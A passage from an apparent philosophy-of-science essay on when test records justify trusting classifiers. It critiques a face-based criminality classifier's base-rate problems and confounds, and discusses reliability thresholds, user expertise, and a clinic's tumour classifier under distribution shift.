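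Wu and Zhang's figure of 95% is the area under the ROC curve, not an accuracy. It is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen convicted person a higher score than a randomly chosen person without a conviction. Suppose the network is wrong about 10% of each group. In their collection, where about 39% of people had convictions or were wanted, about 85% of those it flags would be convicted or wanted. In a population where 1% are, about 8% of those flagged would be. The photographs of the two groups also came from different sources, and critics noticed that the people without convictions more often wore white collars and seemed to smile, so the network may have learned to tell the sources apart.

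Someone who trusts models based on their track records can therefore also reject this classifier, because its record comes from one collection of photographs and a particular suspect comes from a different population. Durán goes further and would deny that the belief that a suspect is a criminal is justified, however accurate the network was. If the network were right about nearly all suspects everywhere, the remaining objection to using it would seem to be largely moral, that people should not come under suspicion because of their faces.

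Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that computational reliabilism lacks a threshold for calling a process reliable, and that this threshold should depend on the moral stakes. The clinic's 5% is such a threshold, and no theorem can determine it. A clinic that uses the classifier only to sort images for a specialist might accept 5%. One that sends patients home based on its result would want a much lower figure and a separate limit for missed tumours.

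Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability depends on the user. Their example is a rescue robot whose screen shows the label "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that there is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's weaknesses will be more cautious. Both see the same output, but the developer forms beliefs by a more reliable process. Test error measures only the machine's part of that process. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that, for most users, the best available basis for trust is certification by institutions that can examine the system for them.

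The strongest reason to ask why a model works is that tests leave out some cases. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) raises three challenges to the theory, one of which is that a device's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. The clinic cannot learn which features those are from test results alone. In the tumour benchmark, nobody could have predicted the score of 70% at one hospital from the score of 93% on three others. But someone who knew that the networks relied on the colour of the stain could have predicted trouble wherever laboratories stain tissue differently, without seeing any images from the new hospital. Understanding how a system works also helps with rare failures. No feasible number of test drives would show that a car's software never ignores a child in the road, but engineers who understand the braking system can at least rule out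 some of the ways it might happen.

This doesn't make B's certificate more useful, because its 21.7% guarantee covers the same population as A's 1.7%, and the proof doesn't identify the features B relies on or show whether they will be present elsewhere. The clinic would need evidence about mechanism, such as experiments that change the stain colour but not the tissue, though such evidence can also mislead, as it did with the heart drugs. For images like the ones A was tested on, its record is sufficient without an explanation. The more the new images differ from those, the more the clinic needs an explanation, and it should still label about a hundred images from the new place before relying on A there.
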